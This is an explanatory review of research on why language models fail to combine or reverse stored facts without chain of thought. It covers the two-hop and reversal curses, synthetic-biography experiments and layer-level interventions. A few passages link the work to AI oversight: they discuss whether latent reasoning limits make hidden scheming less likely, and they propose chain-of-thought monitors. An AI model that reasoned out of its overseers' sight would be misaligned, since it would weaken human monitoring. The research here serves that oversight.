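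Replacing one synthetic fact with a natural one may not be what raised composition from zero to three pairs in ten, because the two experiments differ in other ways. For the fully synthetic facts, Llama made one pass through 68,580 examples. In the experiment with real entities, training made 20 passes with a learning rate more than ten times lower, so each example changed the weights far less. In the rerun, a model also learned only 20 facts at a time, compared with almost 1,400 in the fully synthetic experiment. Smaller weight changes and fewer facts might leave more of a model's existing abilities intact. Isolating the effect of the natural fact would require training models on small sets of purely synthetic facts with the same settings.

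### From a curse to a set of lessons

Balesni and colleagues first published their work in November 2024 as *The Two-Hop Curse*, with a subtitle stating that language models trained on A→B and B→C fail to learn A→C. The name follows *The Reversal Curse*, an earlier paper by the same three researchers and others, which found that a model trained on "A is B" may be unable to get from B back to A. As in the two-hop experiments, the correct answer was no more likely than a random name. *The Two-Hop Curse* presents both failures as possible signs of a fundamental limit on what language models can work out without writing out their reasoning. Balesni and colleagues suggested that such a limit would make models easier to oversee and some kinds of hidden scheming less likely.

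The researchers acknowledged that fine-tuning on fictional couples might be a poor model of how language models normally learn. But they argued that the 30 wordings had taught the models usable facts, as the chain-of-thought scores showed, and that knowledge from fine-tuning seems to resemble knowledge from pretraining. The reversal curse, for instance, occurs with both.

The researchers also looked at real facts, using a large dataset of questions such as who founded the record label of the band The Centurians. They counted only questions where the model knew each individual fact. Leading models still got every question wrong in more than half of the categories without chain of thought, but answered at least some correctly in most categories with it.

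The 2025 revision, retitled *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, reached a different conclusion. Models still performed at chance level when both facts were synthetic, but the experiment with Kevin and Python had shown that they can combine facts from separate documents. Balesni and colleagues now described language models as "undeniably capable" of latent two-hop reasoning. They warned that researchers who test natural facts may mistake memorised answers for reasoning, and that those who test only synthetic facts may mistake a quirk of the experiment for a limit of the model.

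The revision also uses the evidence from real facts to introduce the problem, and no longer to support a general curse. The researchers add that some of the correct answers may be memorised, and that the gap between answers with and without chain of thought may be narrowing as models grow. They left open how the ability to combine facts changes with scale, but newer models do appear to be better. In Redwood Research's *recent llms can do 2 hop and 3 hop*, GPT-4 answers 9.7% of two-hop questions about natural facts without chain of thought, and Gemini 3 Pro answers 60%.

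Balesni and colleagues no longer think that two-hop questions are a good guide to oversight. They recommend testing oversight directly, by having a model attempt realistic tasks while a second model reads the first model's chain of thought and looks for misbehaviour.

The revision fits the evidence better. One kind of success is enough to refute the claim that models can never combine separately learned facts, and repeated failures on fictional couples could not prove that claim. Still, the new wording can suggest more ability than the experiments found. Models can combine facts, but not reliably, since they miss about seven in ten of the pairs they know.

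The term "two-hop curse" originally meant that models scored no better than chance, but it is now used more loosely. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* applies it to the chains with one real fact, where models score far above chance. A later claim to have overcome the curse may therefore mean that a method produced some success where there had been none, or that it improved on partial success.

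### Why should one real fact be enough?

Balesni and colleagues have no explanation for the contrast between Hay and Python. In both cases, the model learns the first hop through fine-tuning, as a link from an invented person to a name it must produce, and it can answer a direct question that starts from that name. But it can often continue from Python to the language's creator, and never, as far as anyone can measure, from Hay to Showing.

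One explanation, proposed in 2024, is that a model represents the bridge entity in one form when it produces the name and needs another form when it starts from the name. This alone doesn't explain why the model does better with Python than with Hay, because it learns to produce "Python" after "Kevin's favourite programming language is" in the same way that it learns to produce "Hay" after "Russ is married to". Something about Python must make the mismatch smaller or help the model overcome it.

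Python and Hay differ in many ways that could explain the result. Python appears in an enormous number of training texts, sometimes as the answer to a question and sometimes as the starting point for another fact. The training data may also include texts that describe a programming language indirectly and then name its creator. Hay, a person in the experiment, appears in only two facts, one about a marriage and one about a birthplace. The experiments can't show which of these differences matters, because they always use a real bridge entity and a real second fact together.

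Researchers could separate these explanations by teaching a model two invented facts that share a real bridge, such as that Kevin's favourite language is Python and that a fictional club has adopted Python as its official language. They could then ask the model which club adopted Kevin's favourite language. A correct answer would suggest that a familiar bridge is enough, and a wrong answer would suggest that the second fact has to come from pretraining.

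The order of the facts matters too. Balesni and colleagues say that models can combine two facts as long as one of them is natural, but in their datasets the natural fact is always the second. The reverse case would start with a fact the model has long known, such as John Lennon's marriage to Yoko Ono, and continue with a new one, such as an invented favourite colour for her. Success with Kevin and Python doesn't imply that a model could give the favourite colour of John Lennon's spouse.

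## Do models fail at other operations on stored facts?

Language models also have trouble with other operations on facts stored in their weights when they must answer immediately. These include using a single fact backwards, checking whether a stored value has some property, and comparing the values stored for two people. Comparing these failures helps separate the difficulty of combining facts from the difficulty of retrieving them.

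### Facts that work in only one direction

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts about celebrities. Thirty facts gave the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Another thirty gave the description first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". The model read each fact in 30 wordings, always with the name and description in the same order. It also read 30 other facts in both orders, in case this taught it that such statements work both ways. The researchers then tested the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, on the first 60 facts, using prompts it had not seen.

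| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |

The 50.0% is lower than the 96.7% partly because reproducing a whole description exactly is harder than producing a name. For the reverse questions, the researchers also compared the probability the model gave the correct name with the probability it gave a random one. They found no significant difference in any of 12 training runs across four sizes of GPT-3. Yet models can easily reverse a statement when it appears in the prompt.

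The same effect appears in a weaker form with real facts. GPT-4 could name a parent for 79% of requests about 1,000 celebrities, which gave the researchers 1,573 pairs of parent and child. Given the parent, GPT-4 named the celebrity for only 33% of the pairs, even though one correct answer in ten attempts was enough. It could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but not Tom Cruise as her son. The comparison favours naming the parent, because the test included only pairs for which GPT-4 had already done so. GPT-4's training may also have made it avoid questions about private individuals, but Llama-1 models without such training were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

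### Why learning "A is B" need not teach "B is A"

During training, a model predicts each token from the tokens before it. The gradient then determines how to adjust every weight so that the loss falls. For a sentence of the form "A is B", ignoring the word "is", the loss is

$$-\log p(A) - \log p(B \mid A).$$

Lowering the loss makes B more likely after A. The reverse question depends on $p(A \mid B)$, which doesn't appear in the loss. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) partly attributes the curse to this one-directional training signal.

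In ordinary probability theory, the two directions are connected by Bayes' rule:

$$p(A \mid B) = \frac{p(B \mid A)\,p(A)}{p(B)}.$$

If a model used this rule to work out its answers, learning one direction would improve the other. But a transformer computes the probabilities for the two directions in separate forward passes from different inputs, and the loss doesn't penalize disagreement between them. Berglund and colleagues suggest that the update may add information about B to the model's representation of A. The loss doesn't reward adding information about A to the representation of B.

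*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for a one-layer transformer. In the paper's model, one block of weights links each A to its B, and another block would have to link each B back to its A. After training on forward facts, the second block has nothing that distinguishes one A from another, so the correct name gets the same score as every other name. The proof holds attention fixed and assumes that the vector for "wife" is the exact opposite of the vector for "husband". It shows how the failure can arise, but large models may differ in ways that matter.

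### What it takes to remove the reversal curse

The most direct remedy is to train on the reverse order as well. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) use every training text twice, once as written and once backwards, while keeping names and other chosen phrases intact. Their models did far better on reversal tasks than ordinarily trained models given the same amount of computation. When both kinds of model were trained on the same texts, reverse training used twice as many tokens, and therefore more computation, and its models also did better on standard tasks. Collecting more text is a poor substitute, because most facts are rare and may appear in only one order even in trillions of tokens.

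Another remedy is to train the model to fill in blanks. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compares Llama with GLM, which was trained this way. GLM scored about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored 0%. A modified form of fine-tuning raised Llama's accuracy by about 70 percentage points.

Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tested why blank filling works. They gave Gemma-3 4B a copy of each sentence with some words hidden, followed by the complete sentence, which it had to predict. If the hidden word is A, the model has to predict A after B has already appeared, which supplies the missing training signal. On the fictional celebrities, Gemma scored 45.0% in reverse, and BERT, an older model built for blank filling, scored 86.4%. When the researchers never hid A, both scores fell to 0%.

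Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the repaired models probably store a fact and its reverse as two entries, rather than as a single fact they can read in either direction. They compared activity in the MLP layers when a model answered a question and its reverse, and the two patterns remained far apart. They also trained a simple classifier to recognise the difference between a fact and its reverse, but it could not reliably tell that difference from the difference between certain pairs of separate facts. The classifier could have missed a more complicated link between the entries.

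Ma and colleagues found an easier remedy that uses no reversed facts. They added statements such as "The name of Alice is Alice" to the training data. These statements don't say whom Alice married, but they change which weights the model ends up with after training. The accuracy of a one-billion-parameter model on reversal questions rose from almost zero to 50%. The added statements make the model predict "Alice", though never from "Bob", so the result is consistent with the failure of blank filling when A is never hidden.

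### Simple questions about 100,000 invented people

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested reversal and several other operations. They trained small models from scratch, so they knew exactly what each model had read. Their main experiments used a 12-layer version of GPT-2 and biographies of 100,000 invented people. Anya Briar Forger, for example, was born on October 2, 1996, in Princeton, studied Communications at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and worked for Meta Platforms in Menlo Park.

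A model trained on one version of each biography correctly answered only 9.7% of direct questions about people who were not in its question-and-answer training. Training on five differently worded versions, with the sentences in random order, raised accuracy above 96%. Allen-Zhu and Li used models trained on such varied biographies for most of the harder tasks, so that missing facts would not explain the failures. They fine-tuned each model on questions about some of the people and tested it on questions about others whose biographies were also in its training data.

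Models could fail even to retrieve part of a fact. A model might give Anya's full birth date correctly but not the year alone, because the year always followed the month and day in training. When every biography named the employer before the city of work, a model could give the employer and then the city, but it did badly if it had to give the city first. The employer determines the city in these biographies, so it acts much like a bridge entity, and naming it first made the city easier to retrieve.

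In the classification task, the model might have to say whether Anya was born in an even month. It has to retrieve October from her name, treat October as month ten, and answer yes. A complete rule for this has only twelve entries, one for each month. Nevertheless, after fine-tuning on 10,000 people, the model was right for just 75.9% of new people, when guessing would give 50%. Suppose that it worked out the answer for a share $s$ of people and guessed for the rest. Then

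$$s + \frac{1-s}{2} = 0.759,$$

so $s$ is about 52%.

Allen-Zhu and Li also trained the model to write the month before the answer in half of its training examples. When it wrote the month first in the test, its accuracy rose to 94.2%. It wrote the right month for 91.0% of people. If it had classified all of those months correctly and guessed right for half of the other people, its accuracy would have been 95.5%. The model therefore made almost no errors in classifying the month once it was in the text.

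In the comparison tasks, the model had to say which of two people was born in a later month of the year, or which had studied a "luckier" subject, based on arbitrary scores the researchers had assigned to 100 subjects. The table shows the results for new people.

| Question | People used in fine-tuning | Baseline | Immediate answer | Stored values written first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even birth month? | 10,000 | 50.0% | 75.9% | 94.2% |
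| Even birth month? | 50,000 | 50.0% | 95.3% | 99.5% |
| Later birth month? | 50,000 | 54.2% | 85.6% | 99.0% |
| Luckier subject? | 50,000 | 50.5% | 53.9% | 99.6% |

Allen-Zhu and Li describe these as failures, but the results for months could equally be a sign of very slow learning, because the model could classify a month without writing it down once it had seen enough examples. Comparing subjects was much harder, and a larger model trained on five million biographies did barely better than guessing after more than 2.5 million examples. Practice at writing out the values helped little when the model had to answer immediately. For identifying even months, with 10,000 people, it raised accuracy from 75.9% to 80.3%.

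The model was much better at replacing a stored value with a number than at doing arithmetic on that number. After fine-tuning on 50,000 people, it could give the luckiness score of a new person's subject 91.7% of the time without naming the subject. When it had to give the remainder after dividing that score by five, it was right only 31.6% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. So it could use a retrieved value in a single forward pass, but had trouble learning some computations on it.

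The 2023 version of GPT-4 had similar trouble with real people. Without chain of thought, it correctly compared the birth dates of 71.1% of pairs born between 1900 and 1950, but only 52.3% of pairs born between 1900 and 1910. It could state nearly all the dates. Allen-Zhu and Li suspect that the amount of training data explains the difference. The narrower range is also harder in itself, because knowing roughly when two people were born is less likely to be enough to tell who was born first.

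The models did worst on inverse search, which asks for a person's name from the details of their life. Even when the question gave Anya's birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and workplace, they almost never produced her first name. Larger models and more varied biographies didn't help. Accuracy improved only when the biographies gave some details before the name, so the question no longer required a reversal. Allen-Zhu and Li doubt that training models to fill in blanks solves the wider problem. They found that BERT-like models struggle even with direct questions, because they may learn to predict "Meta" from "Platforms" without linking the company to the employee.

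### Which failures does chain of thought repair?

These operations have different requirements, even though a model may know all the relevant facts in each case.

| Operation | Example | What the model needs | Does chain of thought repair it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Was Anya born in an even month? | One lookup and a computation on its result | Yes |
| Comparison | Was Anya born in a later month than Sabrina? | Two independent lookups and a computation on both results | Yes |
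| Two-hop question | In which city was Russ's spouse born? | One lookup and another that starts from its result | Yes, in most cases |
| Inverse search | Who was born on October 2, 1996? | A lookup in a direction missing from training | Only if there is another route |

Chain of thought helps with classification, comparison and two-hop questions because it breaks them into steps the model can already perform. The model can write "October" and then classify the word, just as Balesni and colleagues' models could write "Hay" and then recall her birthplace.

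Inverse search has no such intermediate step. If a model can recall Anya's birth date from her name but not her name from the date, it has nothing useful to write between the date and the name, so breaking the question into smaller steps doesn't help.

Given a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice*, GPT-4 could predict the next one 65.9% of the time, but the preceding one only 0.8% of the time. With the Bible, however, it could find the preceding verse by writing down the given verse's number, subtracting one and recalling the verse with the new number. Bible texts on the internet have numbers both before and after each verse, so the model had learned to get from a verse to its number as well as from a number to its verse. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest adding line numbers to important documents so that chain of thought can succeed without looking up a fact in reverse.

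Models therefore fail in at least two ways. For inverse search, the weights may hold no usable link from the question to the answer. For the other operations, the model has every link but has trouble using an intermediate result without writing it down.

Models also eventually learned to classify months for people who had never appeared in classification questions. Karmim and colleagues, who built on the same biographies, found almost no two-hop success for people who had never appeared in contexts that combined facts. The number of intermediate values may explain the difference. Questions about other people had already trained the model on all twelve months, but a two-hop question about a new person can involve a bridge entity that the model has never used as an intermediate step.

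### Do current models still have trouble with reversal?

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as that the band Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club. Direct questions asked for the item that comes later in the Wikipedia text, and reverse questions asked for the earlier one. The models still did worse on reverse questions, but in multiple-choice tests they recognised the right answer equally well for both kinds.

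Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have stored the facts but have trouble recalling them. This is true in a sense, but equal multiple-choice scores don't show that the models have stored the reverse direction. If "Oasis" is one of the options, a model can start from that name, which an open question doesn't provide, and look up where the band first played. This uses the fact in its original direction.

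Thinking before answering helped most with reverse questions and rare facts. Overall, it recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that models had stored but could not reliably state without it. A model might recover a fact by naming possible bands and checking each one. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, found that written reasoning can help models answer even questions about a single fact, partly because the model first recalls related facts. But if the model invents some of those related facts, its final answer is also more likely to be wrong.

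The results for current models don't contradict the near-zero scores on invented facts. A well-known Wikipedia fact may appear elsewhere in the opposite order, so a model can answer the reverse question without generalising from one direction to the other.

### Could reversal and two-hop failures share a cause?

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, propose that a transformer represents the same entity differently when it reads a name and when it predicts one. In "Tom Smith's wife is Mary Stone", the model reads Tom as the subject and predicts Mary as the object. The reverse question, "Who is Mary Stone's husband?", swaps these roles. If the model has not connected its two representations of Mary, it may be unable to use what it learned about her as an answer when she appears in a question.

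They first tested this without names. They gave each invented entity and relation a single vector, so the model did not have to build a representation from the tokens of a name. The training data contained many facts in both directions and others in only one. Ordinary transformers learned to reverse the one-directional facts, with a mean reciprocal rank between 0.81 and 0.98. This measure is 1 if the right answer always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. When the researchers gave each entity a two-token name and trained the models in the usual way, accuracy on the reversed facts was 0.0%.

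Wang and Sun then trained a model to predict the internal representation of the next entity rather than the tokens in its name. This pushed the model to use the same representation in both roles and made reversal possible even with names. But the model did worse when it had more layers or when more entities shared part of a name.

They trace this remaining problem to interference between names. Suppose that a layer builds the representation $a$ of one person from a set of activations $\alpha$, and the representation $b$ of another from $\beta$. In a simplified calculation, one training step with learning rate $\eta$ changes $a$ by

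$$\Delta a = -\eta\|\alpha\|^2\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} - \eta\,(\alpha^{\mathsf T}\beta)\frac{\partial L}{\partial b}.$$

The first term is the change in $a$ that reduces the loss $L$. The second is a side effect of learning about $b$, and it grows with the overlap $\alpha^{\mathsf T}\beta$ between the two sets of activations. Activations for two people with similar names tend to overlap more. A memory layer that keeps the activations apart improved reversal considerably. However, this design relies on each name belonging to exactly one entity, and the researchers had to know in advance where the model would represent each entity.

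The same mismatch could explain why models fail to get from Russ through Hay to her birthplace, as researchers had already suggested in 2024. The remedy that Ma and colleagues used is also a hint of a shared cause. They helped models with reversal by using statements such as "The name of Alice is Alice", which other researchers had introduced to help with two-hop questions.

A mismatch between representations can't fully explain both failures, though. Reversal also lacks a training signal, whereas a two-hop question uses each fact in the direction the model learned. The evidence for the mismatch comes from models trained on artificial facts, and a model that succeeds at reversal hasn't necessarily overcome it. Coda-Forno and colleagues suspect that blank filling merely stores a second entry for each fact. If they're right, it could fix reversal and still leave the model unable to start a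 second lookup from the result of the first.

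## Does the first hop finish too late for the second?

Besides a mismatch between representations, timing could explain why a model fails to get from Russ to Showing. Biran and colleagues propose that models sometimes complete the first hop only after the layers that hold the second fact have run.

If the first hop does finish too late, the bridge entity should appear at higher layers when a model fails than when it succeeds. Feeding the bridge entity back into the lower layers should also fix some of the failures.

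### Where does John Lennon appear?

Biran and colleagues built 82,020 two-hop questions from Wikidata, using entities with many recorded facts as bridges. They studied six open models with 32 to 80 layers, two each from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Pythia families. For each model, they removed the questions it could answer through a shortcut, then drew a sample of successes and a sample of failures. In a success, the model answered both the combined question and the first hop correctly. In a failure, it knew both single facts but got the combined question wrong. The samples ranged from 172 to 656 questions.

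To find the bridge entity, they used Patchscopes, which works like Yang and colleagues' test on Mistral 7B. They saved the hidden state at "Imagine" after a certain layer. They then inserted it into an unrelated prompt that briefly describes Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung and ends with the letter "x", replacing the state at the "x". If the model then named John Lennon, they concluded that the saved state encoded him.

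They inserted the state at every layer, sampled three continuations each time, and counted the test as a success if any continuation mentioned Lennon. In a 32-layer model, each saved state therefore had 96 chances to produce his name. The method can detect entities in lower layers where the logit lens misses them, but with so many chances, some successes may be luck.

The table shows the average layer at which each entity first appeared, leaving out the questions where it never did.

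| Model | Layers | Bridge at "Imagine", successes | Bridge at "Imagine", failures | Answer at last token, successes | Answer at last token, failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 16.2 | 17.5 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 16.9 | 16.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 11.9 | 13.5 | 17.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 29.2 | 30.7 | 35.9 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 4.9 | 14.1 | 13.6 |
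| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 13.5 | 17.2 |

On average, the bridge entity appears before the answer in every model, as the proposed route requires. The evidence that failures begin with a late bridge is weaker. The bridge appears later in failures in four of the six models, but only in Llama 3 8B is the delay as much as three layers, and in Llama 2 7B it is 0.2 layers. In the other two models, the bridge appears slightly earlier in failures. The averages could understate the delay because they leave out any question where the bridge came so late that Patchscopes never found it.

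Patchscopes found the bridge entity in 41% to 78% of failures, compared with 46% to 75% of successes. So models often complete the first hop and still get the combined question wrong. Successes and failures differed more clearly on the second hop, where the correct answer appeared at the last token in 71% to 86% of successes but only 33% to 65% of failures.

Biran and colleagues also looked for the transfer of information from "Imagine" to the last token, both by blocking the last token from reading "Imagine" over seven layers at a time and by checking whether the bridge entity appeared at the last token. In Llama 3 8B, when the model answered correctly, they first detected a transfer around layer 10, shortly after the bridge appeared. When it failed, they first detected one around layer 7, well before the bridge appeared around layer 12. In these failures, the model may be passing information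 on before it has finished the first hop.

In five of the six models, the transfer appeared earlier in failures than in successes, but the two measurements aren't fully comparable. When the model had originally answered correctly, blocking attention counted as evidence of a transfer only if it made the answer wrong, whereas any change in the reply was enough when the model had originally failed. The looser rule for failures makes a transfer easier to detect, so it could make the transfer seem earlier.

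### Sending a late state back down

To give the lower layers a second chance, Biran and colleagues used a method called back-patching, which works as follows:

1. Run the model on the question and save the hidden state at one token position after a high layer, such as layer 20.
2. Run the same question again and, at a lower layer such as layer 8, replace the state at that position with the saved one.
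3. Let the rest of the forward pass continue as usual, and see what the model answers.

In the second run, the layers above layer 8 start from a state that has already been through them once. If the fact about Lennon's spouse is stored in layer 10, the model can now use it. A looped model has a similar second pass built into its architecture.

Back-patching at the last token of the first entity, such as "Imagine", repaired between 32% (Llama 2 13B) and 66% (Pythia 6.9B) of failures. At the last token of the question, it repaired 36% to 62%. All four Llama models had more failures repaired at the end of the question, though the difference in Llama 3 70B was only half a percentage point. Biran and colleagues take this pattern as a hint that the Llama models tend to go wrong at the later stages.

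### What does a successful back-patch prove?

To get these figures, Biran and colleagues searched separately for each question for a pair of layers that led to the correct answer, and one success was enough. The figures therefore don't come from a fixed repair that could be applied to new questions. A 32-layer model has $32 \times 31 / 2 = 496$ possible pairs, and an 80-layer model has 3,160.

With so many attempts, some would succeed by luck. Suppose that each pair had a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing the right answer for reasons unrelated to the bridge entity. If the pairs were independent, the chance of at least one success in a 32-layer model would be

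$$1 - 0.999^{496} \approx 39\%.$$

That is close to the repair rate for Llama 3 8B at the first entity. The one-in-a-thousand figure is invented. Luck should contribute less than this calculation suggests, because neighbouring layers tend to have similar effects and so don't give independent chances. A good control would count how often the same search makes a model name a particular wrong person.

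Where the successful pairs fall is evidence against luck as the whole explanation, because lucky successes would probably be more scattered. In Llama 2 13B, back-patching at the first entity worked best with states from the lower layers, where the first hop happens, and never worked when the state was put into a high layer. At the last token, it worked best when the state was moved from a high layer to a low one.

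Even so, the repairs could have several causes. A second pass at "Imagine" may help the model finish the first hop. A second pass at the last token may let the model reach a fact in the lower layers, as the timing explanation predicts, or it may strengthen an answer that was already present but too weak to become the output. Back-patching shows that the model's weights often contain enough to answer a question it got wrong, but it doesn't identify what was missing from the first attempt.

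Biran and colleagues also report that back-patching preserved 100% of the answers that were already correct. That is, for each of these answers, at least one pair of layers left it correct. A single pair that fixed many wrong answers might still spoil many correct ones. The researchers don't consider back-patching practical, and they say chain of thought would be far more effective for anyone who only wants better answers.

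### Would the right order be enough?

If bad ordering were the only problem, models should often succeed. Balesni and colleagues point out that if facts were spread evenly over the layers, the first fact would sit below the second about half of the time. For $n$ layers, with each fact in one randomly chosen layer, the probability is

$$P(\text{first fact below second}) = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right),$$

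or about 48% for a 32-layer model. Duplicate copies of facts would improve the odds. If each fact had two copies in random places, the order would be unusable only when both copies of the second fact lay below both copies of the first. Ignoring ties, this happens in one case out of six, so the model could combine about 83% of pairs.

But models combined invented facts from separate documents at chance level, and ordering alone can't explain that if facts are spread evenly across layers. Ordering also doesn't easily explain why GPT-4o combined about 85% of the country pairs in SOCRATES but only 6% of the year pairs. The order would have to be right for most of the country questions and wrong for nearly all the year questions.

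The argument is less convincing if facts are not evenly spread across layers. If all lookups used the same few layers, very few pairs would be in a usable order. If a single lookup used most of the layers, a forward pass would have no room for two. In *Back Attention*, Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025) found some evidence for the second possibility in Llama 2 7B. The model gathers information about an entity such as Mozart in layers 7 to 20, then combines it with a relation such as "mother" in layers 20 to 31 to produce the answer. But models do combine some facts, so two lookups must sometimes fit in one pass.

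Balesni and colleagues tried to put the facts in the right order through training. They used Llama 3 8B and the invented couples, and divided the training into three stages:

| Stage | What the model learned | Layers that training could change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First facts, such as whom Russ married | 0–12 |
| 2 | Second facts, such as where Hay was born | 12–24 |
| 3 | Two-hop questions about other couples | All |

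They went through the three stages twice to make the model less likely to forget what it had learned earlier. For comparison, they also trained a model in the same stages without restricting the layers, and another on all the data at once.

The restriction to certain layers slightly lowered the loss on correct two-hop answers, but the loss stayed close to that for random answers, and the model still could not combine the facts. Training in stages also made the model worse at answering questions about single facts and at chain-of-thought reasoning, though it kept both abilities. Some failures may therefore reflect weaker knowledge of the facts, but that alone would not explain performance near chance, because the model still knew both facts in some pairs.

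The experiment is good evidence that putting the facts in successive layers does not by itself solve the problem, but it leaves part of the timing explanation untested. Restricting training to layers 0–12 controls which weights change when the model learns that Russ married Hay, but it doesn't guarantee that "Hay" emerges by layer 12. The new weights might add information about Russ that the upper layers still have to turn into his wife's name, much as Llama 2 7B seems to do with Mozart's mother. "Hay" would then emerge too late for the model to use a second fact stored in layers 12–24. To rule this out, researchers would have to check where the bridge entity appears after the restricted training.

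Their other intervention, which rewarded the model for representing the bridge entity at layer 10, was also inconclusive. The model learned to do this for the couples in its two-hop training examples but not for new ones, so on the test questions the second hop never had an early representation of the bridge entity to use.

Layer order could also matter when a fact is corrected. If the new second fact is stored in a layer before the one where the bridge emerges, the model might answer the direct question correctly but leave its two-hop answer unchanged.

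### What if the answer appears before the bridge?

For some questions, the order seems to be reversed, which is a stronger challenge to the timing explanation. In three of the six models that Biran and colleagues tested, the answer appeared at the last token slightly before the bridge entity did at that position, on average. This is consistent with their proposed route, because the bridge entity had usually appeared at the first entity by then, and the last token might receive it in a form that Patchscopes can't read.

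*Layer-Order Inversion* looked for reversals with a benchmark of questions that require up to four hops. The researchers used Patchscopes on GPT-J-6B, an older open model, and Llama 3 8B. They included only questions where the model answered the combined question and all the single questions correctly. In Llama 3 8B, they compared the first layer where the first bridge entity appeared with the first layer where the final answer appeared:

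| Number of hops | First bridge, at the subject | Final answer, at the last token | Questions where the answer came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 4.6 | 10.1 | 37.2% |
| Three | 4.1 | 4.6 | 46.0% |
| Four | 5.6 | 4.2 | 69.8% |

The percentages cover only the questions where Patchscopes found both entities, between 116 and 258 for each number of hops. The paper states that two-hop questions show no inversion. This is true of the averages, but the answer came first in more than a third of the individual two-hop questions.

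If a model had to find each bridge entity before it could look up the next, the final answer should never appear before the bridge entities. The paper concludes that a strict step-by-step process can't explain in general how models answer such questions.

However, Patchscopes is least reliable in the lowest layers, where most of these early answers appear. It can produce random common names, including countries and cities, that happen to match the answer. The researchers therefore discarded the 90% of outputs least similar to the original question. For four-hop questions in Llama 3 8B, the answer appeared an average of 1.4 layers before the bridge without filtering, and 0.2 to 0.8 layers before it with filtering, depending on the filter. In GPT-J, the final answer does not appear before the first bridge on average, with or without a filter.

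*Layer-Order Inversion* proposes that models use a looser process of recall and extraction. In the lower layers, the words of a question bring up many related facts at once, possibly including the answer, before the model has identified every bridge entity. Attention in the higher layers then selects the information that fits the question. The paper expresses this as a sum over different routes to the answer:

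$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}) = \sum_{\text{routes}} P(\text{route} \mid \text{question})\,P(\text{answer} \mid \text{route}, \text{question}).$$

One route goes through each bridge entity in turn, and another recalls the answer directly. The two can operate together, as they seem to when Claude 3.5 Haiku names Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. The equation is a rule of probability that would hold for almost any mixture of routes, so the evidence for the theory has to come from experiments.

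To see which states matter, the researchers ran each question normally but replaced one internal state with the corresponding state from a run with noise added to the subject's name. They then measured how far the probability of the correct answer fell. Early states at the last few tokens had more effect than those at the subject in GPT-J, but much less in Llama 3 8B. Llama 3 8B, which showed the clearest reversal, therefore relied less on these early states than GPT-J did. A model doesn't necessarily use an answer that researchers can read in its low layers to respond.

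The theory also offers another explanation of back-patching. A state from a high layer may contain information related to the answer, and moving it down may help the lower layers recall that answer without having to complete an interrupted second hop. Existing results fit both explanations, but an experiment could separate them. After finding a back-patch that leads to "Yoko Ono", researchers could replace the information about John Lennon in the saved state with information about Beyoncé. If the answer changed to Jay-Z, the back-patch would depend on the bridge entity. If it remained Yoko Ono, the back-patch would probably be helping the model recall the answer directly.

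### Supplying the bridge by hand

An earlier repair skipped the first hop. Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Memory Injections*, prompted two versions of GPT-2 with text such as "The largest coral reef system in the world is located off the coast of". They turned the missing name, "The Great Barrier Reef", into a vector and added it to the output of an attention layer. This raised the probability of "Australia" by 189% in GPT-2 Small.

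They tried different layers and strengths and reported the best combination for each model and set of questions. The probability of the correct answer rose by an average of 45% to 68% on 106 hand-written prompts and 204% to 424% on 1,000 computer-generated ones. These are relative increases, often from a very low starting point. GPT-2 Small gave the right answer an average probability of about 0.09% on the generated prompts, and a 424% increase would raise a probability that low to only about 0.45%.

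Adding random words usually lowered the probability of the correct answer, so the content of the added vector mattered. Additions worked best at layers 6 and 7 of 12 in GPT-2 Small, and at layers 8 and 14 of 36 in GPT-2 Large. So supplying the bridge while many layers remain helps, as the timing explanation predicts. But an association between the reef and Australia could produce much the same effect without a proper second lookup.

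The method requires someone to know the bridge entity in advance. Biran and colleagues note the same limitation in *Understanding and Patching Compositional Reasoning in LLMs* (Li and colleagues, 2024), which uses knowledge editing to improve the answers. They also warn that knowledge editing can disrupt other parts of a model. Back-patching does not require knowing the bridge, but someone still has to choose the right layers.

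### When the bridge becomes the answer

Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou developed a fix that learns where to look for information. They began with questions in a different word order, such as "Mozart's mother's spouse is", where the correct answer is his father, Leopold. The model can't identify Mozart's mother until it reaches the word "mother", and at that point it hasn't yet processed "spouse".

In 568 such questions about people, Llama 2 7B favoured the correct answer 52.3% of the time. In 42.4% of cases it favoured the bridge entity (here Mozart's mother, Maria), and in 5.3% the first person's own spouse (Constanze). When the model answered with the bridge entity, the last token drew heavily on the state at "mother" around layer 28. That state helped the remaining layers find Leopold, but it raised the probability of Maria even more.

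This partly supports the timing explanation, because the information about Maria arrives when only a few layers remain. But the model may also fail when the second lookup does take place, because the result has to compete with the bridge entity, which the model is already set to output.

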